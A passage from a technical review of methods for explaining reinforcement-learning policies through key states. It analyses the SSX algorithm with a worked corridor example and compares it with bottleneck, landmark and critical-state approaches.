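The path values also depend on both the agent's choices and chance. In a game with a randomly moving ghost, two states can be far apart because the ghost rarely makes the moves needed to get from one to the other, even if the agent always does its part.

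### Counting the paths out of a group

SSX also counts how many paths out of a meta-state go through a given state. Let $T(s',s'')$ be the set of states on the likeliest path from $s'$ to $s''$. The out-path count of state $s$ for meta-state $\Phi$ is

$$C(s,\Phi) = \sum_{\substack{s' \in \Phi \\ s' \neq s}} \; \sum_{s'' \notin \Phi} \mathbf{1}\big[s \in T(s',s'')\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if $s$ lies on the path and 0 otherwise. The first sum is over starting points in the meta-state other than $s$, and the second is over destinations outside the meta-state.

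Take room A, states 1 to 3, as the meta-state. The destinations are 4, 5 and 6.

| State | Out-paths through it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, as no path from 2 or 3 goes back to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | from 1 to 4, 5 and 6 | 3 |
| 3 (doorway) | from 1 and from 2 to 4, 5 and 6 | 6 |

The doorway has the highest count in the room. In room B all counts are zero, because no path leads out of it.

The formula also applies to states outside the meta-state, and SSX uses those counts to determine whether to move a state into a group. State 4 lies on all nine paths out of room A, so its count for room A is 9. That is higher than the doorway's count, which leaves out the three paths that start at the doorway. State 5 has a count of 6 for room A, and state 6 has a count of 3.

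Where several paths are equally likely, the count depends on which of them the algorithm happens to store. This affects the counts for cells in the middle of an open room, but not for a room's only doorway, which every path out has to use.

Each path counts as 1, however unlikely it is. Luss and colleagues suggest that paths could instead be weighted by their likelihood, by replacing the bracket with $\gamma(s',s'')$. But $\gamma$ is larger for less likely paths, so this would give them more weight. Using the probability itself, $e^{-\gamma}$, would give more weight to likelier paths. In the corridor, this gives 0, 1.98 and 4.17 for states 1, 2 and 3, the same order as the plain counts.

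### Placing the states with spectral clustering

Before grouping the states, SSX represents each one as a point in space, with closely connected states near each other. This step comes from spectral clustering, a family of methods for dividing a network into well-connected parts.

Spectral clustering starts from a weight $w_{ij}$ for each pair of states, which is high if the two belong together. Suppose each state $i$ receives a number $f_i$, and each pair incurs a penalty of $w_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2$. Strongly linked states then need similar numbers to keep the penalty low. The total penalty is

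$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2, \qquad L = D - W$$

where $W$ is the matrix of weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the sum of each state's weights. The matrix $L$ is the graph Laplacian. Giving every state the same number costs nothing, but it doesn't separate anything. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the next smallest eigenvalues are the cheapest ways to give the states different numbers. To form $k$ groups, one takes the first $k$ eigenvectors, uses each state's $k$ numbers as its coordinates, and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on the resulting points.

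Suppose each pair of neighbouring states in the corridor has a link of equal weight. The first eigenvector is constant, and the second is as follows.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.56 |

The sign changes between states 3 and 4, so the two groups match the two rooms. This is partly luck. The corridor is an evenly linked chain, and the method would cut it in the middle even if the wall stood between states 1 and 2. In Four Rooms the doorways are real bottlenecks, because each room connects to the next through a single cell.

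von Luxburg explains what kind of grouping this procedure looks for. One could simply minimise the total weight of the links between groups, but the solution often splits off a single point. The normalised cut avoids this by dividing the weight of the links that leave a group by the total link weight of the group. For two groups, it equals the probability that a random walk on the network jumps from the first to the second in one step, plus the probability of a jump the other way. A low normalised cut therefore means that the walk seldom changes groups, which is a sensible property for meta-states. Finding the best cut is computationally hard (NP-hard), and the eigenvectors only solve a relaxed version of the problem. von Luxburg warns that the result comes with no guarantee of quality, and for some ladder-shaped networks it is worse than the best cut by a factor that grows with the size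 of the network.

Luss and colleagues don't make it entirely clear how they apply this to policies. They take the Laplacian of $\Gamma$, but $\Gamma$ contains distances, which are large for states with no likely path between them. Using these distances directly as weights would group the wrong states together. Converting them to probabilities with $e^{-\gamma}$ would solve this, but Luss and colleagues don't mention a conversion. They also don't say which Laplacian they use, although only the normalised versions approximate the normalised cut.

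A more serious difficulty is that von Luxburg's account assumes the weight from $i$ to $j$ equals the weight from $j$ to $i$. In the corridor, the path from 1 to 3 has probability 0.81, and the reverse path has probability zero. Luss and colleagues compute the eigenvectors with a software routine meant for symmetric matrices, so they presumably combine the two directions somehow. A random walk on the symmetric network moves back and forth, which the corridor agent never does. An agent that walked left from 6 to 1 would have the same coordinates, up to a sign, as the one that walks right, so only the out-path counts would distinguish the two policies.

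### The objective and the loop

SSX combines the coordinates and the out-path counts in one objective. With $x_s$ for the coordinates of state $s$ and $c_\Phi$ for the centre of meta-state $\Phi$ (the average of its points), it looks for the grouping that minimises

$$\sum_{\Phi} \sum_{s \in \Phi} \Big[\, \lVert x_s - c_\Phi \rVert^2 - \eta\, C(s,\Phi) \Big]$$

The first term keeps each group compact. The second rewards groups whose states lie on many of the paths out of the group, and $\eta$ sets the weight of this reward. Luss and colleagues say that when $\eta$ is close to zero, the groups tend to be of equal size and transitions between them are rare. A larger $\eta$ tends to produce a few large groups. With this reward, a state that has only a few links to a group can still join it if many of the group's paths go through that state.

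The algorithm works as follows.

1. Assign every state to a random group and compute the centres.
2. For every state and every group, compute the squared distance to the centre minus $\eta$ times the out-path count.
3. Move each state to the group where this score is lowest.
4. Recompute the centres and the objective.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the objective changes by less than a set amount.

Luss and colleagues found the method stable for $\eta$ between 0 and 5. That is surprising if they use the raw counts, because the two terms have very different sizes. With the coordinates above, the squared distances in the corridor add up to at most 1, while the out-path counts can add up to 12. Any $\eta$ above about 0.043 then gives the groups 1–4 and 5–6 a better objective value than the two rooms. The imbalance grows with the number of states. If a room has 25 cells, including the doorway, and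 the agent's path to the goal crosses ten cells beyond it, the doorway alone has a count of 240. The software may rescale the counts, but Luss and colleagues don't mention this.

### Whether the loop converges

Luss and colleagues list the convergence of this algorithm among their theoretical results. Their one-sentence proof relies on the objective being bounded and decreasing at every iteration. The objective is bounded, but it does not always decrease.

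The argument comes from k-means, the standard clustering algorithm, which is the same loop without the out-path term. Mahon and Lapata (2025), in *K*-Means*, write it out for an extended version of k-means. Moving a point to a nearer centre lowers the sum of squared distances, and so does moving each centre to the average of its points. This sum falls whenever anything changes, so the algorithm can never return to an earlier grouping. There are only finitely many groupings, so it has to stop. Their version adds a penalty for the number of groups, but the argument still works because moving a point between groups doesn't change the penalty.

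In SSX, moving a state changes the out-path counts. When state 4 joins room A, it changes from a destination to a starting point. The doorway's count drops from 6 to 4, and state 2's count drops from 3 to 2. Step 3 can move several states at once and scores every move with the old counts, so it doesn't account for these changes.

The corridor is enough to show that the objective can rise. The table uses the coordinates from the spectral step and $\eta = 0.2$.

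| Groups | Squared distances | Out-paths | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 and 4–6 | 0.17 | 9 | −1.63 |
| 1–4 and 5–6 | 0.30 | 12 | −2.10 |
| 1–5 and 6 | 0.63 | 10 | −1.37 |
| all in one group | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Suppose the loop starts from the two rooms. State 4 scores 0.27 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.53 for room A and 0.05 for room B, so it moves to A. State 5 scores −0.59 for A and 0.00 for B, so it also moves to A. State 6 scores 0.26 for A and 0.03 for B, so it stays. Moving state 4 alone would lower the objective to −2.10, but the two moves together raise it from −1.63 to −1.37. State 5's move looks good only because step 3 uses the old counts. In the next round state 6 also joins A, and the objective rises to 1.00, its maximum in this corridor. After that no state moves, so the loop stops with all six states in one group.

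The objective could still rise if a path's destination did not count as lying on the path, as one could argue it should not. This change would lower the counts for states outside the group. From the same starting point, only state 4 moves in the first round, and the objective falls to −2.10. State 5 follows in the second round because its count for the larger group is 4, and the objective rises to −1.37. The loop then stops at a worse grouping than the one it started from.

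These examples refute the proof, but they don't show that the loop can run forever, and it may well stop in practice. The supplementary material to *Information based clustering* describes an algorithm with a similar problem. Some updates can make the objective worse, and a general proof of convergence is hard to find, but the algorithm converged in all of more than 1,000 runs. For an explanation, the quality of the final grouping matters more than whether the loop stops, and in the corridor the loop can stop at the worst grouping.

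Hartigan's version of k-means offers a repair. It moves one point at a time and accounts for how the move shifts the centres. As *A Batched Hartigan's k-Means Clustering* (2026) points out, every accepted move lowers the objective, so the algorithm has to stop. It sweeps through the points until no single move lowers the objective, whereas the usual algorithm reassigns all points in one batch. *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2026) examines this difference in detail. SSX could do the same as Hartigan's version if it recomputed the whole objective, including all counts, before accepting a move. Starting from the two rooms with $\eta = 0.2$, it would move state 4 into room A, reject every further move, and stop with an objective of −2.10. This would take longer, because the out-path counts are already among the slowest parts of the method.

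Even a valid proof of convergence would not guarantee that the final grouping couldn't be improved by moving a single point. *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (Li, Metel and Takeda, 2025) shows this for plain k-means with five points on a line, at −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5. From certain starting centres, k-means ends with the first three points in one group and the last two in the other. The centres are then −2 and 2, so the point at 0 is equally far from both and stays in the first group. Moving it to the second group would reduce the sum of squared distances from 8.5 to about 5.2, because both centres would shift.

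Li and colleagues also note that the result of k-means depends heavily on where it starts. SSX starts from a random assignment, so two runs on the same policy may produce different meta-states. Running the algorithm several times and keeping the grouping with the lowest objective would reduce this risk.

### Large state spaces

Four Rooms is small enough for SSX to process every state. For larger games, SSX uses only the states within $N$ moves of the current one. Luss and colleagues used six moves for Door-Key, where the agent has to get through a door and sometimes needs a key, and eight for Pong. The number of these states grows quickly with $N$ but doesn't depend on the size of the board.

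The path matrix $\Gamma$ limits how large $N$ can be, because it has an entry for every pair of states. If the number of states triples with every move, eight moves lead to 6,561 states and 43 million entries, or about a third of a gigabyte at eight bytes each. Ten moves lead to 59,049 states and about 28 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes of memory that Luss and colleagues had. The time to compute the matrix grows as

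$$O(|S|^2 \log |S|)$$

where $|S|$ is now the number of states in the neighbourhood. Where the policy visits only a small part of the state space, one can restrict the matrix to the likelier regions. The eigenvectors are cheaper, since SSX needs only as many as there are groups.

The out-path counts perhaps take the most computation, according to Luss and colleagues, and SSX needs them both to form groups and to choose strategic states. Sampling reduces this computation by checking the paths to only a random fraction of the states outside a group. In the corridor, sampling only state 6 would give counts of 0, 1 and 2 for states 1, 2 and 3, which preserves their order. In Minipacman, a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost, sampling cut the computing time for the counts by about half, and Pacman's position in the main strategic state moved by less than one square on average.

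Luss and colleagues also checked how much the choice of $N$ matters in Minipacman. They ran SSX with $N$ from 3 to 6 on the same starting boards and compared the main strategic states. Pacman's position differed by 0.70 squares on average between $N = 3$ and $N = 4$, and by 1.29 between $N = 5$ and $N = 6$. The ghost's position differed more, by up to 2.59 squares, which they attribute to its random moves. Removing three random pieces of food from the starting board shifted Pacman by 0.63 squares. They call the comparison across values of $N$ a measure of faithfulness, but it compares explanations with each other, not with the policy. The results are reassuringly stable, though a difference of more than one square is not trivial on a 10 × 7 board.

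SSX also needs a simulator, because the path values depend on how the environment responds to the agent's actions. In Pong, Luss and colleagues had no access to the opponent's policy, so they estimated the transitions by simulation. Needing a simulator makes SSX harder to use than methods that work from recorded runs. For example, someone who has only a robot's logs cannot find out how likely the robot is to reach states that don't appear in them.

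### Choosing the number of groups

The user chooses how many meta-states SSX forms. Luss and colleagues say they chose the number "through cross-validation to satisfy human understanding", which seems to mean they tried several numbers and kept the one whose groups made the most sense to people. They also suggest using knowledge of the task, or increasing the number until the objective hardly improves.

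Spectral clustering has its own rule of thumb for choosing the number of groups, the eigengap heuristic. One sorts the eigenvalues of the Laplacian from smallest to largest and looks for a jump. If the first four are close to zero and the fifth is much larger, the network probably has four well-separated parts. von Luxburg notes that this works well for clear groups but is ambiguous for blurred ones. The corridor is an ambiguous case because its eigenvalues, 0, 0.27, 1, 2, 3 and 3.73, have no obvious jump.

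In Four Rooms, Luss and colleagues used settings that produce four groups, so the algorithm found where the rooms are but not how many there are. For a task without visible rooms, a user doesn't know how many groups to aim for, and different settings can merge or split the stages a reader sees in the policy.

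## Choosing key states as intermediate goals

Once SSX has formed its meta-states, it picks strategic states inside each one to show where the agent is heading. In the meta-state that contains the goal, the only strategic state is the goal itself. For any other meta-state $\Phi$, Luss and colleagues look for the states $g_1, \dots, g_m$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} C(g_i,\Phi) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i<j} \max\big(\gamma(g_i,g_j),\ \gamma(g_j,g_i)\big)$$

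The first sum adds up the out-path counts, so it favours states that lie on many of the policy's most likely paths out of the group. The second sum, weighted by $\lambda$, covers every pair of chosen states and is meant to keep them far apart.

SSX needs the second sum because states with high counts tend to be neighbours. In the earlier example of a room with 25 cells, the doorway has a count of 240. If the agent can enter the doorway from only one cell, that cell has a count of 230. If SSX used only the counts, it would choose that cell next, and a reader who already knows about the doorway would learn nothing from it.

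### Path length or path probability

Luss and colleagues define $\gamma(s,s')$ as "the value of this maximum likelihood path", and they kept that wording in the 2023 conference version. "Value" could mean the path's weight, which a shortest-path algorithm returns, or its probability.

The second sum works as intended only if it uses the probability rather than the path weight. States that are far apart have a large path weight, so subtracting weights would favour close neighbours. The formula also takes the larger of the weights in the two directions, and a weight is infinite if the policy never leads from one state to the other. In the corridor, the weight from state 3 back to state 2 is infinite, so SSX could never choose both. An agent on its way to a goal rarely retraces its steps, so this would rule out most pairs in most tasks.

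With probabilities, a pair incurs a penalty of up to $\lambda$ if the policy is likely to lead from one state to the other, and none if it never does. Two neighbouring cells on separate routes then count as "far apart", so the term has little to do with distance on the map. The probability reading would also fix the clustering of $\Gamma$ and the suggestion to weight out-paths by their likelihood, both of which go wrong with weights.

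### Picking states one at a time

There are about 75 million ways to choose five states from a group of 100, so SSX uses a greedy algorithm, which takes the best next state each time and never goes back:

1. Start with no strategic states and a score of zero.
2. Add the state that gives the set the highest score.
3. Repeat step 2 as long as the score changes by at least a set amount.

Choosing five states from 100 this way takes only 490 evaluations.

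In room A of the corridor, the out-path counts of states 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 3 and 6. The path probability is 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 from state 1 to state 3. The table shows how much each state would change the score.

| Already chosen | Add state 1 | Add state 2 | Add state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | $-0.81\lambda$ | $3 - 0.9\lambda$ | |
| 3 and 2 | $-1.71\lambda$ | | |

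SSX chooses the doorway first, with a score of 6. Adding state 2 raises the score if $\lambda$ is below 3.33. Adding state 1 after the doorway always lowers the score, because no path out of the room from any other state passes through state 1.

With $\lambda = 1$, the best set is states 3 and 2, with a score of 8.1. State 2 is a poor intermediate goal, though, because the agent only passes through it on the way to the doorway. A larger $\lambda$ would exclude it, but the value needed depends on the size of the task. In the room with 25 cells, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 230 to exclude the cell in front of the doorway.

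Luss and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 50 in Four Rooms, 1 in Door-Key, and 0.1 in Minipacman and Pong. Five states form ten pairs, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is at most 1, which equals the contribution of a single out-path. In Minipacman and Pong, the penalty therefore does little more than break ties, unless the software rescales the counts.

The stopping rule, as printed, also has a flaw. It checks the size of the change in the score but not its direction, and it does so after the algorithm has already added the state. With $\lambda = 1$ in the corridor, adding state 1 changes the score by −1.71. The size of that change is well above the threshold of 0.1 that Luss and colleagues list, so the algorithm keeps state 1 and returns the whole room. Their experiments seem to have used a better rule, which required each additional state to raise the score by at least 10 percent. In the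 corridor, state 2 passes this test because it raises the score by 35 percent, while state 1 fails because it lowers the score.

In their appendix, Luss and colleagues give a simpler definition: a strategic state is the last state on a path before the path leaves the meta-state. In the corridor, only the doorway fits this definition, whatever the value of $\lambda$. In the larger room, the cell in front of the doorway no longer counts as strategic. One could then use the out-path counts only to rank the exits. This would probably give better explanations than the main formula, at least for tasks with clear exits.

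### How good the greedy choice is

Luss and colleagues prove that their objective is submodular, which means that a state adds less to a large set than to a small one. For a score $f$ and any state $w$ outside $V$, this requires

$$f(U \cup \{w\}) - f(U) \;\ge\; f(V \cup \{w\}) - f(V) \quad \text{whenever } U \subseteq V$$

The last two rows of the table show this for state 1, which costs $0.81\lambda$ after one state and $1.71\lambda$ after two.

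The proof is short. Adding $w$ changes the score by its out-path count minus $\lambda$ times its links to the states already chosen. The count is the same for both sets. The larger set has all the links of the smaller one and perhaps some more, and no link is negative. The gain for the larger set is therefore lower by

$$\lambda \sum_{v \in V \setminus U} \max\big(\gamma(v,w),\ \gamma(w,v)\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

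The argument holds whether $\gamma$ is a weight or a probability, so it doesn't help to decide between the two.

Luss and colleagues infer from submodularity that greedy selection finds high-quality sets. Under a well-known guarantee, the greedy algorithm reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63 percent, of the best possible score for a given number of states. But the guarantee also requires the score to be monotone, meaning that adding a state never lowers it. Adding state 1 lowers the score in the corridor, so the guarantee does not apply as it stands.

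The greedy choice can fall below 63 percent. Suppose three states have counts of 12, 11 and 11, and $\lambda$ is 20. From each state with 11, the policy leads to the state with 12 with probability 0.9 and never to the other state with 11. The greedy algorithm takes the state with 12 first. Adding either of the others would then change the score by 11 − 18 = −7, so it can do no better than 12. The two states with 11 would together score 22. Guarantees exist for scores that can fall as states are added, but they apply to other algorithms and usually require a score that is never negative. The SSX score can be negative. With $\lambda = 50$, for example, states 2 and 3 of the corridor score −36.

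This matters very little in Minipacman and Pong, because the total penalty is at most 1 and the greedy algorithm's score is therefore within one point of the best possible. The risk is greater in Four Rooms, where $\lambda$ is 50, but a person can check the result there by looking at the map.

### What SSX shows in four games

In Four Rooms, the strategic states are the doorways. In the two rooms next to the goal room, SSX picks the doorway into the goal room first. A person can summarize this by saying that the agent heads for the doorways and prefers the one that leads straight to the goal room.

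For the other three games, SSX produces rows of pictures. Each row shows a few states from one meta-state and ends with a strategic state marked in pink. This is probably the state that SSX chose first, in which case it is the one with the highest out-path count, and $\lambda$ does not affect the choice.

Luss and colleagues trained two policies for Door-Key, one for a locked door that needs a key and one for an unlocked door. They applied SSX at three points in one run of each policy. In both runs, the strategic states match the stages a person would expect. With the locked door, they show the agent facing the key, then picking it up, and later opening the door. With the unlocked door, they show the agent facing the door, then passing through it, and later reaching the goal.

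The pictures are hard to follow. They show only the 7 × 7 squares in front of the agent, so much of the picture can change when the agent turns on the spot. With the unlocked door, a reader might also expect the agent to move closer to the door instead of only facing it. Luss and colleagues answer that a strategic state explains the policy, not human intuition. That is fair, but SSX looks only six moves ahead in this game, and they accept that this limits how close the agent gets to the key. A reader therefore can't tell whether the policy or the six-move limit determined the picture.

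In Minipacman, the EAT policy is rewarded for eating all the food and gets nothing for eating the ghost. The HUNT policy has to eat the ghost, which it can do only after eating a pill, and gets nothing for food. In the main example for EAT, one strategic state shows Pacman eating food and another shows it avoiding the ghost and ignoring the pill. In a further example, Pacman keeps eating food even though the ghost has become edible. For HUNT, one strategic state shows Pacman approaching the ghost after eating the pill. Another shows it retreating over squares it has already cleared because the ghost is near the pill.

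To see all this, a reader has to compare the blue squares, which still have food, with the empty black ones. A strategic state is also a complete board, with the positions of Pacman, the ghost and every piece of food. The ghost moves at random, so the agent may never reach exactly that board. The reader has to guess which parts of the picture matter.

In Pong, the agent is a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained for 50,000 episodes. In one example, the ball is flying towards the upper wall and the opponent is in the upper half. The strategic state shows the agent's paddle near the bottom. Luss and colleagues suggest that the agent can wait there to see where the opponent moves before choosing an angle. In the other example, the agent's paddle stays above the ball, which they interpret as preparing to hit the ball downwards, away from the opponent.

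These interpretations are plausible, but SSX supplies only the boards, and researchers who know the game and the reward supply the reasons. The board would look the same if the agent had picked up a habit of resting its paddle near the bottom. It would help to run the policy many times from the same starting board and count how often it comes close to the strategic state, but Luss and colleagues do not report this test.

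### How much the strategic states shift

Luss and colleagues compared different values of $N$, the number of moves that SSX looks ahead, on starting boards from a run of HUNT. The table gives the average difference between the main strategic states for two values of $N$. The differences for Pacman and the ghost are in squares, and the difference for food is based on the square root of the number of squares where one board has food and the other doesn't.

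| Values of $N$ | Pacman | Ghost | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 0.57 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.78 | 2.23 | 0.93 |
| 3 and 6 | 1.14 | 2.59 | 0.84 |

Small differences are partly inevitable because Pacman can't get far in so few moves. As a rough estimate of chance, two random squares in a straight passage, one within three moves of the start and the other within four, are 2.7 squares apart on average. For five and six moves, the average is 4.0. The measured differences of 0.70 and 1.29 are well below these, so SSX does find something stable about where Pacman goes. Luss and colleagues say that the differences generally grow with the gap between the two values of $N$. This is true for the ghost but less clear for Pacman, whose position differs more between $N = 5$ and $N = 6$ than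 between $N = 3$ and $N = 6$.

In the test with three pieces of food removed, repeated ten times for each starting board, the ghost shifted by 1.61 squares and Pacman by 0.63. The food distance was 1.32, which the paper describes as close to three pieces. Three pieces would give 1.73, so 1.32 is closer to two. Perhaps Pacman would have eaten some of the missing food along the way anyway. If this test also used HUNT, the stability is less impressive, because that policy gets no reward from food.

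### Bottleneck states

Researchers have long looked for intermediate goals to help agents learn, rather than to explain their policies. A bottleneck is a small region that an agent must pass through to reach a larger part of the environment, such as a doorway, or a key that opens further levels of a game. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods for finding bottlenecks. Most start with a network that links two states if some action can take the agent from one to the other. An algorithm then picks out the bottlenecks, and the agent learns a separate small policy for reaching each one.

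One such algorithm, Q-Cut, looks for the cheapest way to cut the network between a start state and a goal, where the cost is the total transition probability across the cut. The corridor has no cheapest cut because every link is equally strong. Another approach, from Şimşek and Barto, uses a measure called betweenness, which closely resembles the out-path count:

$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq t;\ s,t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}$$

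Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that go through $v$. The weight $w_{st}$ can make some pairs count more than others. With all weights equal to 1, the six states of the corridor score 0, 4, 6, 6, 4 and 0, so the doorway ties with state 4, just beyond it. SSX avoids this tie because it counts only paths that leave the doorway's own group. Betweenness handles equally short routes better because it divides the credit among them, while SSX gives all of it to whichever path it has stored.

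The more important difference is that betweenness uses a network of possible moves, while SSX uses a network of the moves the policy makes. If a room has two doors and the agent always takes the left one, both doors may be bottlenecks, but only the left one can be a strategic state. Klissarov and colleagues see it as an advantage that bottlenecks depend on the environment and not on the reward, because an agent can reuse them in new tasks. This is a drawback for explaining a policy, since two agents with opposite habits would get the same explanation.

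Some methods find bottlenecks that depend on the policy, although Luss and colleagues call bottlenecks independent of it. McGovern and Barto, for example, looked for states that occur in an agent's successful runs and not in its unsuccessful ones, so their result depends on how the agent behaves. Şimşek and Barto set the weight $w_{st}$ to the reward an agent can expect on the way from $s$ to $t$, so their bottlenecks depend on the task.

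In *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a simple calculation to show why intermediate goals speed up learning. A walker starts at 0 and has to reach $N$, stepping forward with probability $p$ and back otherwise. It needs $N/(2p-1)$ steps on average, which is 50 for $N = 10$ and $p = 0.6$. If the walker is given 1, 2, 3 and so on as goals to reach in order, the average falls to 26. The formula for this second average matches a walker that immediately undoes every step back. In their method, a language model reads a description of the task and writes small test functions that recognise key states during training. In some tasks, this helped groups of agents find their first success up to ten times faster. Because these key states come from the task description, they show which states a sensible agent should pass through, regardless of what a particular agent does.

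### Landmarks

In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) define a bottleneck state strictly, as one that every path to the goal passes through under any policy. To test a state, they put a heavy penalty on it and a small reward on the goal. If an agent can still expect a positive return, it can avoid the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. They use bottlenecks to guess at wishes that people leave unstated. For example, a tourist who asks the way to a museum may assume that the route crosses the river and the city centre, and so not mention this to an agent that plans to use the metro.

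*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) applies a similar requirement to a single policy. It describes a state by facts that are true or false, such as "at the airport". A landmark is a fact that must hold at some point on every possible way to the goal. A policy landmark only has to hold at some point in every run of the given policy that reaches the goal. If an assistant plans a trip to catch a flight, being in a taxi may be a landmark of its policy but not of the task, since other plans might not use one. The summary lists the landmarks and the order in which the policy reaches them: the station, the shuttle station, the airport, gate 10, the plane.

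A fact such as "at the airport" leaves out everything else about the state, so the reader doesn't have to guess what matters, as they would with a complete Minipacman board. However, someone has to describe the task in facts beforehand. TLdR also needs a model of the task and a policy stored as a table, so it does not directly suit a network that plays from pixels.

To find the landmarks, TLdR translates the policy into an ordinary planning problem with one action for each state the policy can reach. The action requires the facts of that state and makes true every fact that could result from the policy's choice, and no fact ever becomes false again. Because this simplified problem allows every real run and some impossible ones, any fact that all its plans require must also hold in every real run. The landmarks it finds are therefore genuine, but it can miss some. Sreedharan and colleagues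 also give a larger translation that finds them all, though they used the smaller one in their tests on standard planning problems.

| Domain | Landmarks of the task | Landmarks of the policy | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 5.2 | 8.8 | 104.8 |
| Elevator | 4 | 7 | 13.2 |
| Tireworld | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
| Triangle Tireworld | 0 | 6.25 | 3,973 |

The figures are averages over four or five problems per domain and exclude facts that are true at the start or part of the goal. Triangle Tireworld shows most clearly why the policy matters. The task itself has no landmarks, but its policies, which average almost 4,000 reachable states, have about six.

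Sreedharan and colleagues also checked whether people would choose landmarks themselves. Participants saw a diagram of a policy for a travel or delivery task and picked four of 13 facts as subgoals for a summary. Five or six of the 13 were landmarks. The researchers excluded people who failed questions about the policy. The remaining 41 participants made 164 choices, and 125 of these (76 percent) were landmarks, compared with about 42 percent expected from random picks. This is good evidence that landmarks match people's idea of a subgoal, but it does not show that seeing landmarks helps people predict the agent.

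The strict definition can identify too many states as landmarks or too few. If a policy nearly always takes the same route, almost every state on the route is a landmark. In the corridor, the agent passes through every state in every run, so the definition doesn't distinguish the doorway from the other states. Sreedharan and colleagues recommend starting with the landmarks of the task in such cases and adding those of the policy on request. If a policy has several routes, a single rare detour around a state is enough to stop it from being a landmark. Suppose the assistant sends the traveller through the station in 999 runs out of 1,000 and by taxi in the other. The station is then not a landmark, although any useful summary would mention it. SSX handles both cases better because it ranks states by their counts and considers only the most likely path between two states. However, it doesn't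 guarantee that the agent will pass through a strategic state.

A landmark can also join facts with "or", such as being at one door or the other. With enough alternatives, such a formula could cover every state the policy reaches, making the summary as long as the policy. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) instead handles multiple routes by sorting the runs by strategy, then looking for states, or clusters of states, that all runs of one strategy pass through. An agent that uses two doors would have two strategies, each with its own door as a landmark.

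Strategic states and landmarks both show what the agent passes through but not what a decision is for. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by linking actions to other actions in the same plan, considering which policies could have been best if the environment had been different. In Door-Key, for example, one could ask whether the agent would still fetch the key if it could not then open the door. If not, the agent fetches the key in order to open the door, whereas the SSX pictures show only that one comes before the other. The method requires a planner whose planning process one can intervene on, while SSX can work from the policy's moves alone.

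## Choosing key states by how much the action matters

Critical states are those where an agent loses a lot if it makes a mistake. Finding them requires comparing the agent's possible actions instead of its paths. They often differ from the states that serve as intermediate goals. For example, an agent can pass through a doorway in every run and still lose very little if it makes a mistake there.

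The corridor has had no good critical state so far, but adding a pit below state 2 creates one. Suppose the agent's moves are now certain, so it steps right in every state. It could also stay, step left or step down. Stepping down from state 2 drops it into the pit, which ends the run with a reward of −1. Stepping down anywhere else hits the wall and leaves it where it is. Reaching state 6 still earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

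In state 2, stepping right is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$, because the reward comes three steps later. Stepping down is worth −1, so the gap between the best and worst actions is 1.729. In state 3, stepping right is worth 0.81. The worst action is stepping left, which delays the reward by two steps and is worth 0.656, so the gap is only about 0.154. State 2 is therefore the critical state, while the doorway, state 3, is still the strategic state. A person needs to know about both states to understand where the agent is going and that it walks past a pit on the way.

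### Measuring what is at stake

The most common measure is the gap between the best and the worst action value:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) calls a state critical if the gap between the policy's highest and lowest action scores exceeds a threshold. HIGHLIGHTS, a method for selecting clips of an agent's runs, uses the same gap. VIPER uses nearly the same gap to weight states when it fits a decision tree.

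One can instead compare the best action with the average action, or with the second-best. In the corridor, the three measures give different results.

| State | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| 2 (beside the pit) | 1.729 | 0.485 | 0.073 |
| 3 (doorway) | 0.154 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.190 | 0.098 | 0.100 |

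The gap to the second-best action does not account for the pit. Staying in state 2 is almost as good as stepping right, so this measure ranks state 2 below states 3, 4 and 5. It shows where even the smallest mistake does harm, rather than where a mistake could be disastrous.

The gap to the average action can be used to detect the pit, but its size depends on how many harmless actions the agent has. If state 2 had 99 harmless actions and one that led into the pit, the pit would add less than 0.02 to the gap. A related measure is the variance of the action values. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, credit this measure to Karino and colleagues, who weighted all actions equally. In the corridor, the variance is 0.518 in state 2 and 0.003 in state 3.

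A different approach ignores action values and uses the entropy of the action probabilities, which is low when the agent strongly prefers one action:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

If an agent has learned to be choosy only where the choice matters, its critical states are the ones with low entropy.

### The critical states of Huang and colleagues

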